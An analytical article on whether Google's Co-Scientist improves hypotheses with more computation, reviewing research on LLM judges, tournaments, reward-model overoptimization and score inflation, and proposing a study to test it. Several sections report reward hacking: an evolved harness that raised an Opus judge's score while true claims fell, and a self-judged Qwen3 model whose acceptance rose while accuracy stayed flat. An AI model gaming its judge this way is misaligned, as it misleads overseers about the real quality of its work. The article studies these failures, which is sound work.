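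chance of failure ≤ (1 − p_cs)^N + 2N × e^(−KΔ²/8) + 2N × e^(−(N−1)Δ²/8)

The second term covers bad luck in the matches, and the third covers an unrepresentative pool of opponents. Chen and colleagues point out that an incorrect answer with an unusually high win rate would still break the guarantee. Co-Scientist's tournament is closer to the league, because a hypothesis stays in after a loss.

Both versions only select among candidates from the same source. The theorem therefore implies that a longer run will pick a better winner, but not that later candidates will be better than earlier ones.

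### The test on GPQA

Chen and colleagues tested both tournaments on GPQA, a set of over 1,000 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each wrote half of the candidate answers and made half of the comparisons. The league raised accuracy from 45% to 53% with 16 candidates, and the knockout raised it from 45% to 55% with 64. These gains are real because GPQA has an answer key that neither model wrote.

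Accuracy stayed far below 100% because many questions don't meet the conditions. Chen and colleagues then selected the questions on which some but not all candidates had been correct and the models had tended to favor the correct ones. In new runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. But selecting them requires the answer key, so someone with an open scientific question can't tell whether it is of this kind.

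The gains also depended on the subject. On another set of questions, accuracy in engineering rose with the number of candidates for every model, while in philosophy Llama did better than Qwen or the mixture. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can compare two chains of reasoning side by side and find the faulty step, but that comparing answers doesn't help much if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Then p_comp may be close to 0.5 or even lower.

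### How repetition magnifies a judge's errors

Suppose a judge compares the same two answers many times and the majority decides. If the comparisons are independent, the majority is right this often:

| Number of comparisons | Judge that is right 60% of the time | Judge that is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The two judges differ little in accuracy on a single comparison, but when each decides by majority vote over 101 comparisons, one is nearly always right and the other is usually wrong. The second judge's majority verdicts also become more consistent as comparisons are added, so a ranking built from them would look more reliable while becoming less accurate.

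Repeated calls to one model are less independent than this calculation assumes. Randomness changes the wording and sometimes the verdict from call to call, but every call uses the same model and the same two texts. If the model learned something false about a protein during training, the mistake will probably influence most of the calls.

For example, suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on five of eight pairs and 10% of the time on the other three. Its average accuracy is 60%, like the better judge in the table. But taking the majority of 25 comparisons per pair raises its accuracy only to 62.5%, because the majority is right on five pairs and wrong on three. After this judge gets a pair wrong, it has a 77.5% chance of getting the same pair wrong on the next call, compared with 40% if its errors were independent.

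A judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't show how much repetition would help. In the Stanford study, Claude was right about only 53.3% of pairs of new research ideas. Even if it were equally likely to be right on every pair, it would need about 375 independent comparisons per pair to reach 90% accuracy. Its true accuracy could also have been below 50%, in which case extra comparisons could make its judgments less accurate.

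### Where extra scoring stops helping

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a judge's error repeated judging can remove. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, each wrote 128 solutions per problem, covering competition mathematics, programming tasks and puzzles. Each model then scored its own solutions one at a time, in pairs or in groups of four. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 20 times and recorded, for each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, how often the incorrect one scored at least as high.

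If p is the chance of this mistake on a given pair, then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

Buvanesh and colleagues call the first part squared bias and the second part variance. A pair that the model decides by coin toss contributes 0.25 to each. A pair that it always gets wrong contributes 1 to squared bias and nothing to variance. So variance can fall because the model has become reliably right or reliably wrong.

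In the experiments, variance generally fell as the models did more scoring. Squared bias also fell at first, because averaging corrects occasional mistakes on pairs the model usually gets right, but then leveled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring in groups of four, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. By the 20th round, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the error, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that it would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited scoring. The accuracy of the selected answers leveled off an average of 14.3 points below what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same 128 candidates.

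A larger model had the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged eight of its own attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent works by typing computer commands. Its accuracy leveled off about 9 points below a perfect judge's. It compared summaries of the attempts, so some of its errors may be due to details missing from the summaries.

One of the mathematics problems shows how a consistent error can arise and be corrected. The task was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, which is 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 gave this answer and 67 gave 576. When one of the wrong solutions was scored alone, the model gave it a 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When the same solution appeared in random groups of four, the model gave it a 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one such group, the model compared the two answers and found that the wrong solutions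 depended on the assumption that all three numbers were greater than 1.

This supports Co-Scientist's choice to compare hypotheses instead of scoring them one by one. But here the model could also check the smaller answer by putting its numbers back into the equations, a kind of check that a judge comparing two hypotheses about ALS usually doesn't have.

Co-Scientist's pseudocode pairs hypotheses with similar ratings, which may be a disadvantage. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method that pairs solutions with similar scores, and its variance fell more slowly than with random pairs, probably because close comparisons are harder. But on the programming tasks, the method had lower bias than random groups of four.

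Using a different model as the judge reduced the errors that remained after repeated judging. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen as the judge of Qwen's solutions, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so these gains don't show that a different judge would help without being more capable. Another model, Gemma-4-E4B, was about as biased as Qwen on the programming tasks, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Different models evidently make partly different mistakes, and a system that uses Gemini in every role can't use those differences to correct its errors.

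An experiment with GPT-OSS-20B provides the most encouraging result for Co-Scientist. The model combined existing solutions into new ones over ten rounds, much as the Evolution agent does with hypotheses. Without any scoring, enlarging the pool from 8 solutions to 128 took about 16 times the computation and lowered final accuracy on programming tasks by 6 points. On one task, a type of invalid answer spread from 5.8% of the pool to 40%. When the model scored the pool after each round and dropped the lower-scoring half, larger pools improved accuracy instead. A model's judgments of its own work can therefore improve a loop's output by an external measure, at least when the model can recognize the failures.

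### Finer scores, repetition and split criteria

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, are more optimistic about scaling up the judge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of attempts at the same Terminal-Bench task, one successful and one failed, and measured how often it scored the successful one higher. They improved the model's accuracy in three ways.

- Finer scores raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%. A language model assigns a probability to each score it might give, and Kwok and colleagues averaged over these probabilities on a 20-step scale instead of taking the single likeliest score.
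- Sixteen repetitions raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%.
- Splitting the criteria raised it to 78.3%. The judge assessed separately whether an attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right format and whether the logs showed errors. Any one of these criteria alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%.

Finer scores work by capturing slight preferences that a coarse scale hides. On one database task, a judge using a five-point scale rated the two attempts equally in 88 of 100 trials and rated the correct one higher in the other 12. With averaged scores on the 20-step scale, it rated the correct attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times.

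Kwok and colleagues agree that repetition reduces variance but not bias, and they attribute its diminishing returns to correlated errors on the harder examples. Their tournament results show similar diminishing returns. They collected 20 attempts at each of 89 tasks, and an attempt picked at random succeeded 52.6% of the time. Using a tournament with 2,570 comparisons in total to pick the attempts raised the success rate to 65.8%, and a full round-robin with 13,111 comparisons raised it only to 67.4%.

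Thirteen points is still a lot for a judge that needed no extra training. In the main test, Gemini chose among five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

But Gemini's task was easier than that of Co-Scientist's judge. Gemini was assessing another model's work, so it was less likely to make the same mistakes. It could also see the commands and their results. In the database task, the log showed that the agent in the failed attempt had never properly checked its new query against the original database. Co-Scientist's judge has no such record for a hypothesis until someone does the experiment.

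Kwok and colleagues also had Gemini score attempts step by step. The rank correlation between step number and score, which would be 1 if the score rose at every step, averaged 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones. They take this as a sign that the score tracks progress, and the difference gives some support for that. But scores mostly rose in failed attempts too. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much they rose, so the rise may have been smaller in those attempts. Still, a judge's score can rise through most of a run that ends in failure, which is a reason for caution about Co-Scientist's rising curves.

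### Defects the judge cannot see

In *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026), a model that reads images rated 15 dense academic figures from screenshots and called 14 of them perfect. A program that measured the position of every element found only three without layout defects. The screenshots cut off whatever lay outside the frame, so looking at them again could not have revealed defects there. Some overlaps were also too small for the model to make out. Part of the disagreement comes from the question, because the model was checking whether each figure had the required content, while the program measured layout.

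When Claude Sonnet 4 revised slides using comments from the same judge, the image model, the number of layout defects rose. The number fell by 73% when it used the measuring program's reports instead, though some decrease was likely because that program also produced the final score.

Li and Shi argue that longer reasoning and repeated sampling eventually stop helping because they draw only on what the model already contains, whereas a test result adds new information. On 15 hard programming tasks, longer reasoning solved 73% to 87%, depending on the settings. Best-of-N selection with a perfect judge also reached 87%. Revising the code after seeing failed tests solved 98% to 100%.

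Their argument proves less than it may seem to, because rereading can reveal a mistake without adding any information. In one of their own comparisons, a review without test results raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 13 out of 15, while a review with test results raised it from 11 to 14. Adding the output of a linter, a program that checks the form of code without running it, did not change the final number, because the bugs appeared only when the code ran.

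A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction. The experiments were small, but the point about the screenshots doesn't depend on the sample size.

### What kind of task is judging a hypothesis?

What each judge could see helps explain why the results differ. In mathematics, the problem and the solution contain everything needed to check the answer, so extra computation helps until the remaining errors are mainly consistent ones. A coding agent's log usually contains signs of success or failure, and a judge finds more of them by reading the log several times with specific questions. The layout defects often didn't appear in the screenshot, and in those cases extra computation couldn't help the judge find them.

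Some flaws in a hypothesis, such as a contradiction, a missing control or a conflict with a published paper, are visible in the text, and more reviews should catch more of them. But before the experiment, no text contained the answer to whether KIRA6 stops leukemia cells from growing, so a judge could only predict the result from the biology it had learned. This resembles the knowledge-heavy questions on which Chen and colleagues expect comparisons to help little, and to some extent the cropped screenshots.

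That is an inference, because none of these four studies had a model judge untested hypotheses, though Claude's lower accuracy on new ideas than on finished papers supports it. The comparison with screenshots is a little too pessimistic, because published biology contains clues about how an experiment will turn out that a judge can learn to use. In Wen and colleagues' study, however, GPT-4.1 learned to do this mainly through training on the outcomes of past ideas, not by being asked more often.

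The extra matches in a long Co-Scientist run probably make the ranking more stable and push down hypotheses with visible flaws. The hypotheses that remain at the top have been through many reviews and presumably have few such flaws left, so the true ones differ from the false ones mostly in ways the judge can't detect.

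## How a closed loop can raise its score without raising quality

In Co-Scientist, match results determine which hypotheses the Evolution agent rewrites and what advice goes into the agents' prompts. Over many rounds, this can move the hypotheses toward the judge's preferences much as training would, even though Gottweis and colleagues are right that the rating is "not the direct optimization target". The hypotheses improve if the judge's preferences depend only on quality, but if it also responds to other things, the rating can rise faster than quality, or rise while quality falls.

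### Adapting to a judge without training

In the published ALS debate, the judge preferred Idea 1 partly because its antibodies were commercially available. If Idea 1 becomes a leader, the Evolution agent derives new hypotheses from it, and more of the next round will use off-the-shelf antibodies. Advice in the prompts spreads the preference faster than selection does, because the Meta-review agent puts the preference into words and Gemini can follow it in the next draft.

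The judge's preferences also spread by two less obvious routes. First, the Reflection agent adapts its reviews to the tournament results, and the judge reads those reviews when it decides later matches, so a preference from early matches can come back to the judge as a reviewer's criticism. Second, the Meta-review agent writes an overview of the research area from the top-ranked hypotheses, and the Generation agent uses this overview as input for new hypotheses.

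Co-Scientist's one safeguard is that a rewrite competes with its parent instead of replacing it. This protects good hypotheses from rewrites that the judge recognizes as worse, but a rewrite that is worse in a way the judge misses will still win.

Some of what the loop passes on does concern correctness. On a test that Gottweis and colleagues built from recent biology preprints, adding the meta-review feedback raised the AUC of Co-Scientist's correctness reviews from 0.521 to 0.597. On the GPQA questions, the same feedback made almost no difference (0.629 to 0.634), but rewriting by the Evolution agent raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%. If each percentage comes from one answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest subset, the gain is about one standard error and could be luck, but it is still an improvement on an external measure.

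### Selecting on an imperfect score

A simple model shows how much of a rise in the score comes from higher quality. Suppose the judge's score for a hypothesis is its quality plus a bias, which covers everything else the judge responds to, such as length or confident wording. Quality and bias vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that Co-Scientist writes 100 hypotheses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

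The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Quality and bias contribute equally to the score, so we expect half of this rise, about 1.8, to be a real gain in quality and the rest to be score inflation.

More generally, if r is the correlation between score and quality, then

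expected quality of the best-scoring hypothesis = 2.51 × r

In the example, r is 1/√2, or 0.71. The table gives the result for other values.

| Correlation r | Expected quality of the winner | Percentile among all hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 60th |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 73rd |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 90th |
| 0.71 | 1.77 | 96th |
| 1 | 2.51 | 99th |

In every row, including the first, the winner's score is 2.51 standard deviations above the average score, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell which row applies.

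Co-Scientist's place in this table is uncertain, but it is probably above the first row. Gottweis and colleagues entered GPQA questions as research goals and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. The top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. For research-like questions, the best available figure is the AUC of 0.597 for Co-Scientist's reviews, which the judge reads. This AUC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 if half of all answers are correct and the scores follow normal distributions.

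Even a judge that weak would be useful. With an AUC of 0.597, it would give the top score out of 100 answers to a correct one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. But this calculation assumes the judge is as reliable about the highest-scoring answers as about ordinary ones.

Under the same assumption, more computation always raises the winner's expected quality, but it raises its score by more. Going from 100 hypotheses to 1,000 raises expected quality from 1.8 to 2.3 and the score from 3.5 to 4.6.

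### When bias is easier to produce than quality

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The relationship between ratings and quality can break down in a closed loop because the Evolution agent creates new variants of proposals, and changing how much bias favors a proposal may be much easier than changing its quality. For example, Gemini can reword a proposal in many ways, but finding a better explanation of ALS is hard.

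Suppose the Evolution agent writes 100 versions of a leading hypothesis and the judge picks the one it rates highest. The versions differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of one round when the versions differ more in bias, and when changes that raise the judge's rating tend to reduce quality.

| Standard deviation of bias | Correlation between quality and bias | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
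|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1/3 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1/2 | 6.6 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the score rises more than twice as much as in the first, while quality rises less than half as much. Quality does not rise in the third row and falls in the fourth, although the score still rises nearly twice as much as in the first row.

The turning point follows from the covariance between quality and score. If quality has standard deviation σq, bias has standard deviation σb, and the correlation between them is ρ, then

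gain in quality = 2.51 × (σq² + ρ × σq × σb) / (standard deviation of the score)

This is negative whenever ρ is below −σq/σb. The more freely bias varies, the weaker the conflict needed to make quality fall.

Detail is a plausible source of such a conflict. Suppose there is a 20% chance that damage to nuclear pores contributes to ALS. A rewrite names the protein responsible and the type of cellular stress, each with a 50% chance of being right. The chance that the whole hypothesis is true falls to 5%, yet many readers would find the detailed version more convincing. The detail makes the hypothesis easier to test, but if "better" means more likely to be true, the rewrite is worse. Both the ALS meta-review and the debate prompt reward this kind of detail.

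The gains from a judge's bias can also run out. If the judge favors hypotheses that name a protein, naming one stops winning matches once every hypothesis does it. The score may then level off or start to depend more on substance, but whether this happens in practice has to be measured.

### Reward models that were pushed too far

The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to improve a chatbot. Asking people to check every optimized answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, and measured how the large model's score changed.

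The large model's score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the chatbot would otherwise produce. Formally, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N selection is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This makes d about 1.2 for the best of 10, 1.9 for the best of 100 and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. When the researchers trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning instead, the formula was d × (α − β × ln d).

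The formula extends the selection model above. If the correlation r is constant, the expected quality of the best of N is almost exactly 1.3 × r × d for all three values of N, so it is linear in d, like the α term. The β term describes how the smaller model becomes less reliable as selection reaches more unusual answers.

The true score peaks at d = α/2β. If β were a fifth of α, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, and best-of-N selection would need about 1,400 candidates to reach it. A loop can diverge much further with fewer candidates, because each round starts from the winners of the last. Ten rounds of picking the best of 20 take only 200 candidates, but their divergences can add up to as much as 20.5. Best-of-N selection would need about two billion candidates to match that. If the same curve applied to the loop, quality would peak after about three rounds.

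Those constants are illustrative, and Co-Scientist's judge is far more capable than the small reward models in the study. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, could withstand more optimization. The study also used another model's scores as the true scores, so it shows how one model's score diverges from another's.

### Hypotheses with answers in a table

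In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested optimization against a language-model judge, using hypotheses whose truth anyone can look up. They wrote down their predictions and decision criteria before each of 17 stages, which limits how far researchers can adjust an analysis to get the result they want.

The hypotheses concern two public tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small neural-network designs on three image datasets. Each design has six connections, each using one of five operations. HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of settings for training a simple network. Each hypothesis is a claim that some change helps more, or less, under a certain condition.

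One example of a claim is that adding a particular filter to one connection helps less when another connection is missing. A program checks this by averaging over the 12,500 designs to which the change applies. The benefit was smaller by 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 percentage points on the three datasets. Yang and Shi required a difference of at least 2 points on all three, so they counted the claim as false because the first dataset fell 0.07 points short. Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true, so a claim picked at random has an 11% chance of being true.

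Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the hypotheses, ten per run. In the simplest setup, which Yang and Shi call direct generation, the model writes all ten in a single call. The other setups add a "harness", the instructions and steps around the model. A harness can assign roles such as critic, ask for a larger pool of drafts, or include a rule for choosing among them.

In each of three rounds, Opus read the scores of earlier versions of the harness and proposed three new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version. Nobody trained any model's weights. The process resembles the part of Co-Scientist's loop that feeds advice back into the prompts, except that here the loop revises the instructions and each run starts with new hypotheses.

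### The harness evolved for a judge's score

In one version of the experiment, the loop optimized the sum of two ratings by Opus, one for novelty and one for quality, each from 1 to 10. The loop never used the tables. Yang and Shi then compared the resulting harness with direct generation, using 24 new runs of each. The last column of the table counts true claims to which a panel of other models had assigned a probability below 50%, a rough measure of true and non-obvious ideas.

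| Benchmark and model | Share of claims that are true | Judge's score (2 to 20) | True but doubted claims per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 79% → 43% | not scored | 3.54 → 4.25 |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 87% → 28% | 8.25 → 8.88 | 6.96 → 2.75 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT | 69% → 26% | 8.04 → 8.63 | 4.08 → 2.58 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 82% → 43% | 8.12 → 9.17 | 5.33 → 4.33 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 90% → 42% | 8.17 → 9.96 | 5.38 → 4.25 |
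| HPOBench, GPT | 89% → 35% | 8.33 → 8.63 | 3.33 → 3.50 |

The judge's score rose wherever Opus gave one, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. When Opus later judged the Sonnet runs on NAS-Bench-201, it also preferred the evolved harness. The loop had used only Sonnet and NAS-Bench-201, so the other five rows show that the effect carried over to other models and another benchmark.

Under the evolved harness, the models made fewer correct claims, and in four of the six rows they also made fewer claims that were both true and doubted. In most rows, then, the extra failures can't be defended as a way to get more ideas that are both novel and correct.

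The evolved instructions led to this by banning two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". On NAS-Bench-201, these were the kinds most often true. Claims about which operation a change replaces were true 27.5% of the time and claims that involve removing a connection 17.3%, compared with 6.7% for the rest. The share of Sonnet's claims outside the two banned kinds rose from 3% to 74%.

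The change in topic doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy, because the evolved instructions also led the models to make worse claims of the same kind. On HPOBench, all claims from the evolved harness belong to the least obvious group, and 35% to 43% of them are true. Of the claims in that group from direct generation, 80% to 96% are true. On NAS-Bench-201, direct generation produced too few such claims for a comparison.

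Before any optimization, the judge had looked fairly trustworthy. In 72 trial runs, its quality rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of true claims, and its novelty rating was higher when other models considered the claims less likely (a correlation of −0.58). But the loop could raise the total score through novelty alone. The quality correlation also came from ordinary runs, where nobody was trying to raise the score, so it did not establish that higher scores would mean more true claims under optimization.

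The loop produced this result after trying only nine new versions of the harness, with six runs each. Opus wrote these versions and could read the definition of the score and work out what would raise it, whereas the rewrites in the selection model were random. The result also conflicts with the idea that more test-time compute means better hypotheses. The evolved harness used 24,000 to 35,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run. Direct generation used only 3,500 to 5,900 but produced about two to three times as many true claims.

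Yang and Shi also checked whether Opus had merely responded to persuasive wording, since the evolved instructions specify how to write the one-sentence explanation of each claim. With the explanations removed, Opus still preferred the evolved harness's claims in four of the six comparisons, and the preference came from novelty. GPT-6 Astra, a second judge from another company, caught part of the problem, rating those claims more novel but lower in quality in all six comparisons. But its total score barely changed (0 to 0.33 points higher) and so did not reveal that most of the claims were now false.

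Yang and Shi call this a case study because it concerns one harness from one optimization run. The judge was also instructed to consider whether experts would find the claims surprising, and to give novelty as much weight as quality. Co-Scientist's judge evaluates hypotheses partly on correctness and reads reviews based on the literature, which should make this particular failure less likely, though it is unknown by how much.

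### The harness evolved for truth

Yang and Shi ran the same kind of loop with a different score, the number of claims that were true according to the tables but that other models rated unlikely. One of the two runs with this score found nothing better than direct generation. The other produced a harness that drafts 30 claims and then chooses ten in a separate call, keeping claims that the model rates at least 55% likely but predicts other models will rate below 50%.

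To measure the benefit, Yang and Shi calculated how many more claims were true than a panel of models had predicted. If the panel gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, the claim adds 0.7 to a run's total when it is true and subtracts 0.3 when it is false. In 24 new runs with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, the harness beat direct generation by 1.77 on this measure. The share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%, and the number of true but doubted claims rose from 3.54 to 5.17 per run.

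This is encouraging for systems like Co-Scientist, because the harness uses no outside information while it runs. Sonnet selected from its own drafts and did better than chance. About 75% of the drafts were true, compared with 83% of those it kept. Each pool contained about 22 true claims, so a perfect selector could have kept ten true ones every time. Sonnet's selections closed about a third of the gap between 75% and 100%.

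A variant that kept the ten claims most likely to be true raised the share of true claims just as much, from 75% to 82%. But it did no better than direct generation against the panel's predictions, because it mostly kept claims that everyone expected. So a model can raise the share of true claims by selecting from its own output, but whether those claims are also surprising depends on the selection rule, which in this case was chosen partly using the tables.

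The gain in surprising truths is less certain than the size of the test suggests, because the harness's 240 claims include only 93 different ones. Removing the ten that contributed most reduces the gain over the original direct runs from 1.77 to 0.07. When Yang and Shi allowed for this repetition, the 90% interval widened from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30, and the gain measured against Sonnet's own predictions was no longer significant. They also chose this harness from 19 evaluations after seeing the results, although the new runs guard against bias from that choice. They tested it with only one model and one benchmark.

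The mechanism is also unclear. When asked separately, Sonnet rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had rejected, so it wasn't following the rule as written.

Yang and Shi's own scoring had a flaw earlier in the project, in the part based on models' opinions. They had the panel estimate only the probability that a change would help *more* under a condition, and treated the remaining probability as the chance that it would help *less*. But the panel usually predicted no difference, so the score treated every true "less" claim as one the panel had predicted, and only "more" claims could count as surprising. Letting Opus read 100 experimental results before proposing appeared to double its number of surprising truths on NAS-Bench-201, from 1.08 to 2.12 per run, but nearly all of that gain came from a shift toward "more" claims. The flawed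 score passed three pre-registered confirmations before an outside audit revealed the error.

### Why more judges may not reveal the problem

A natural remedy for one judge's bias is to add other judges. This helps with errors that differ between judges, but not with shared error. Suppose judge j gives a hypothesis the score

score = q + c + e

where q is its quality, c is an error that all the judges make, and e is an error peculiar to judge j. Now add 1 to q and subtract 1 from c. Every judge's score stays the same. A hypothesis that is better by one point therefore gets the same scores as one that all judges overrate by one point, and no analysis of the scores can distinguish them. Yang and Shi cite this result, that shared error can't be identified from judges' scores alone, from Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

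The four language models' unanimous preference for Co-Scientist's answers has the same ambiguity, and averaging the scores of more judges helps only up to a point. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6, the variance falls only to 70%, and even a thousand judges would leave 60%. Afrin and Shihab use the covariance between judges' errors to limit how much a search can exploit an average of their scores. Their bounds favor combining judges whose errors are less correlated, but they note that doing so does not by itself address unobserved bias.

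*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of errors that several judges miss. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewarding each model according to its own verdicts on its answers. The models worked with their reasoning suppressed, which kept them weak at the task. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. By the end, the judge was accepting more than nine in ten of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every correct one.

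The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families. A strict panel of three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) accepted 55% of them. If an answer needed all three votes and the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge would have had to accept about 82% of these answers. Neither stronger judges nor training against the panel's verdict solved the problem, but Zhou found a "de-anchored" reward that kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers at zero. "De-anchored" presumably means that the judge's verdict no longer depends on having seen the proposed answer. That suits problems with a single answer that the judge can work out alone, unlike an open question about ALS.

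Zhou's loop changed the model's weights, which Co-Scientist's does not. Most current models would also solve nearly all of these problems if allowed to reason. Zhou points out that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so scores can inflate only slightly when a system is nearly always right. They can inflate much more for new scientific hypotheses, most of which are presumably false.

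Afrin and Shihab's guarantee also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, as Co-Scientist's does, but only if the judges remain calibrated given everything the search has already tried. A judge that is accurate about first-round hypotheses may be less accurate about tenth-round ones, which are developed from the winners of earlier rounds. Gottweis and colleagues compared ratings with correct answers on GPQA, but they grouped the answers by rating and not by when Co-Scientist wrote them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judge stayed as accurate as the runs went on.

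## A study that would settle the question

Google's claim about computation holds only if highly rated hypotheses are better than low-rated ones and late hypotheses are better than early ones. Either could be true without the other. One study could test both by sampling high-rated and low-rated hypotheses from the beginning and end of the same runs, then measuring their quality without using the system's judge.

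Gottweis and colleagues sorted the hypotheses for 203 research goals into time buckets. If Google kept the texts, the study could use them instead of generating new ones.

### Four groups of hypotheses

The researchers would count the first two buckets of each run as early and the last two as late. Co-Scientist's judge would rate all these hypotheses again in a new tournament, with random opponents and an equal number of matches for each, so the new ratings would avoid the effects of timing and matchmaking on the original ones. The researchers would then sample hypotheses from the top and bottom fifths of each period.

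- The early, high-rated group is what a user would get by stopping the run early.
- The late, high-rated group is what a user gets from the full run. Comparing it with the early, high-rated group is the most direct test of the claim.
- The early, low-rated group shows whether the judge could tell good hypotheses from bad ones before the loop had adapted to its preferences.
- The late, low-rated group shows whether the judge still could afterward. It also shows whether a longer run improves the weaker hypotheses, which the published curves leave out.

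Late hypotheses may be rewrites of the same few leaders, so the sample should include at most one from each set of near-copies.

The assessors must not be able to tell which group a hypothesis came from. A language model could rewrite all the hypotheses to one template and length, as in the Stanford study, and a scientist could check that each claim was preserved. Presentation can strongly affect assessments. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which a mostly stylistic rewrite of 60 papers raised their scores from AI reviewers. But a common length may remove useful detail from the late hypotheses. Showing some assessors the original texts would reveal how much the rewriting changed assessors' preferences.

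### What the results would mean

| Late leaders against early leaders | High-rated against low-rated | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Better by about as much as the ratings predict | High-rated better in both periods | Supports the claim |
| Better, but by less than the ratings predict | High-rated better, perhaps less clearly in late output | Partial score inflation |
| No better | High-rated better | The judge can select, but the extra rounds add nothing |
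| No better | No difference | Refutes the claim for this measure |
| Better | No difference | Longer runs help, but the ratings don't show which hypotheses are better |

In the third case, users should run the system briefly and keep the top-rated hypotheses.

Researchers can test what the ratings predict by having experts compare high-rated and low-rated hypotheses from the same period. Suppose the two groups are 400 internal points apart and experts prefer the high-rated hypotheses 64% of the time, which corresponds to 100 Elo points. Every 100 internal points then corresponds to 25 points on the experts' scale. If the late leaders are 200 internal points above the early ones, their expected lead on the experts' scale is 50 points, so experts should prefer them 57% of the time. A preference of about 54% would mean that half of the rise was inflation.

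A difference as small as 57% versus 54% would take about 1,500 comparisons to detect, even if researchers knew the conversion rate exactly. A study of realistic size could detect a large improvement or rule one out, but it could only roughly estimate partial inflation.

### How many hypotheses the study needs

The usual standard is 80% power with a 5% two-sided test. This means the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If experts compare late and early hypotheses in pairs and prefer the late one with probability p, the number of pairs needed is

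n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True preference for late output | Equivalent Elo gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 783 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 |
| 76% | 200 | 27 |

If experts preferred the higher-rated hypothesis as often as the judge does after a 200-point rise, 27 pairs would be enough. A more sensible minimum is 194 pairs. If experts split evenly on those, the 95% interval would run from 43% to 57%, which would rule out a 60% preference for the higher-rated hypotheses.

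Expert error makes a real improvement look smaller. Suppose the late hypothesis is better in 80% of pairs, but an expert identifies the better one only 60% of the time. The late hypothesis then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of comparisons, and detecting that advantage takes 543 pairs, compared with 20 if experts were always right.

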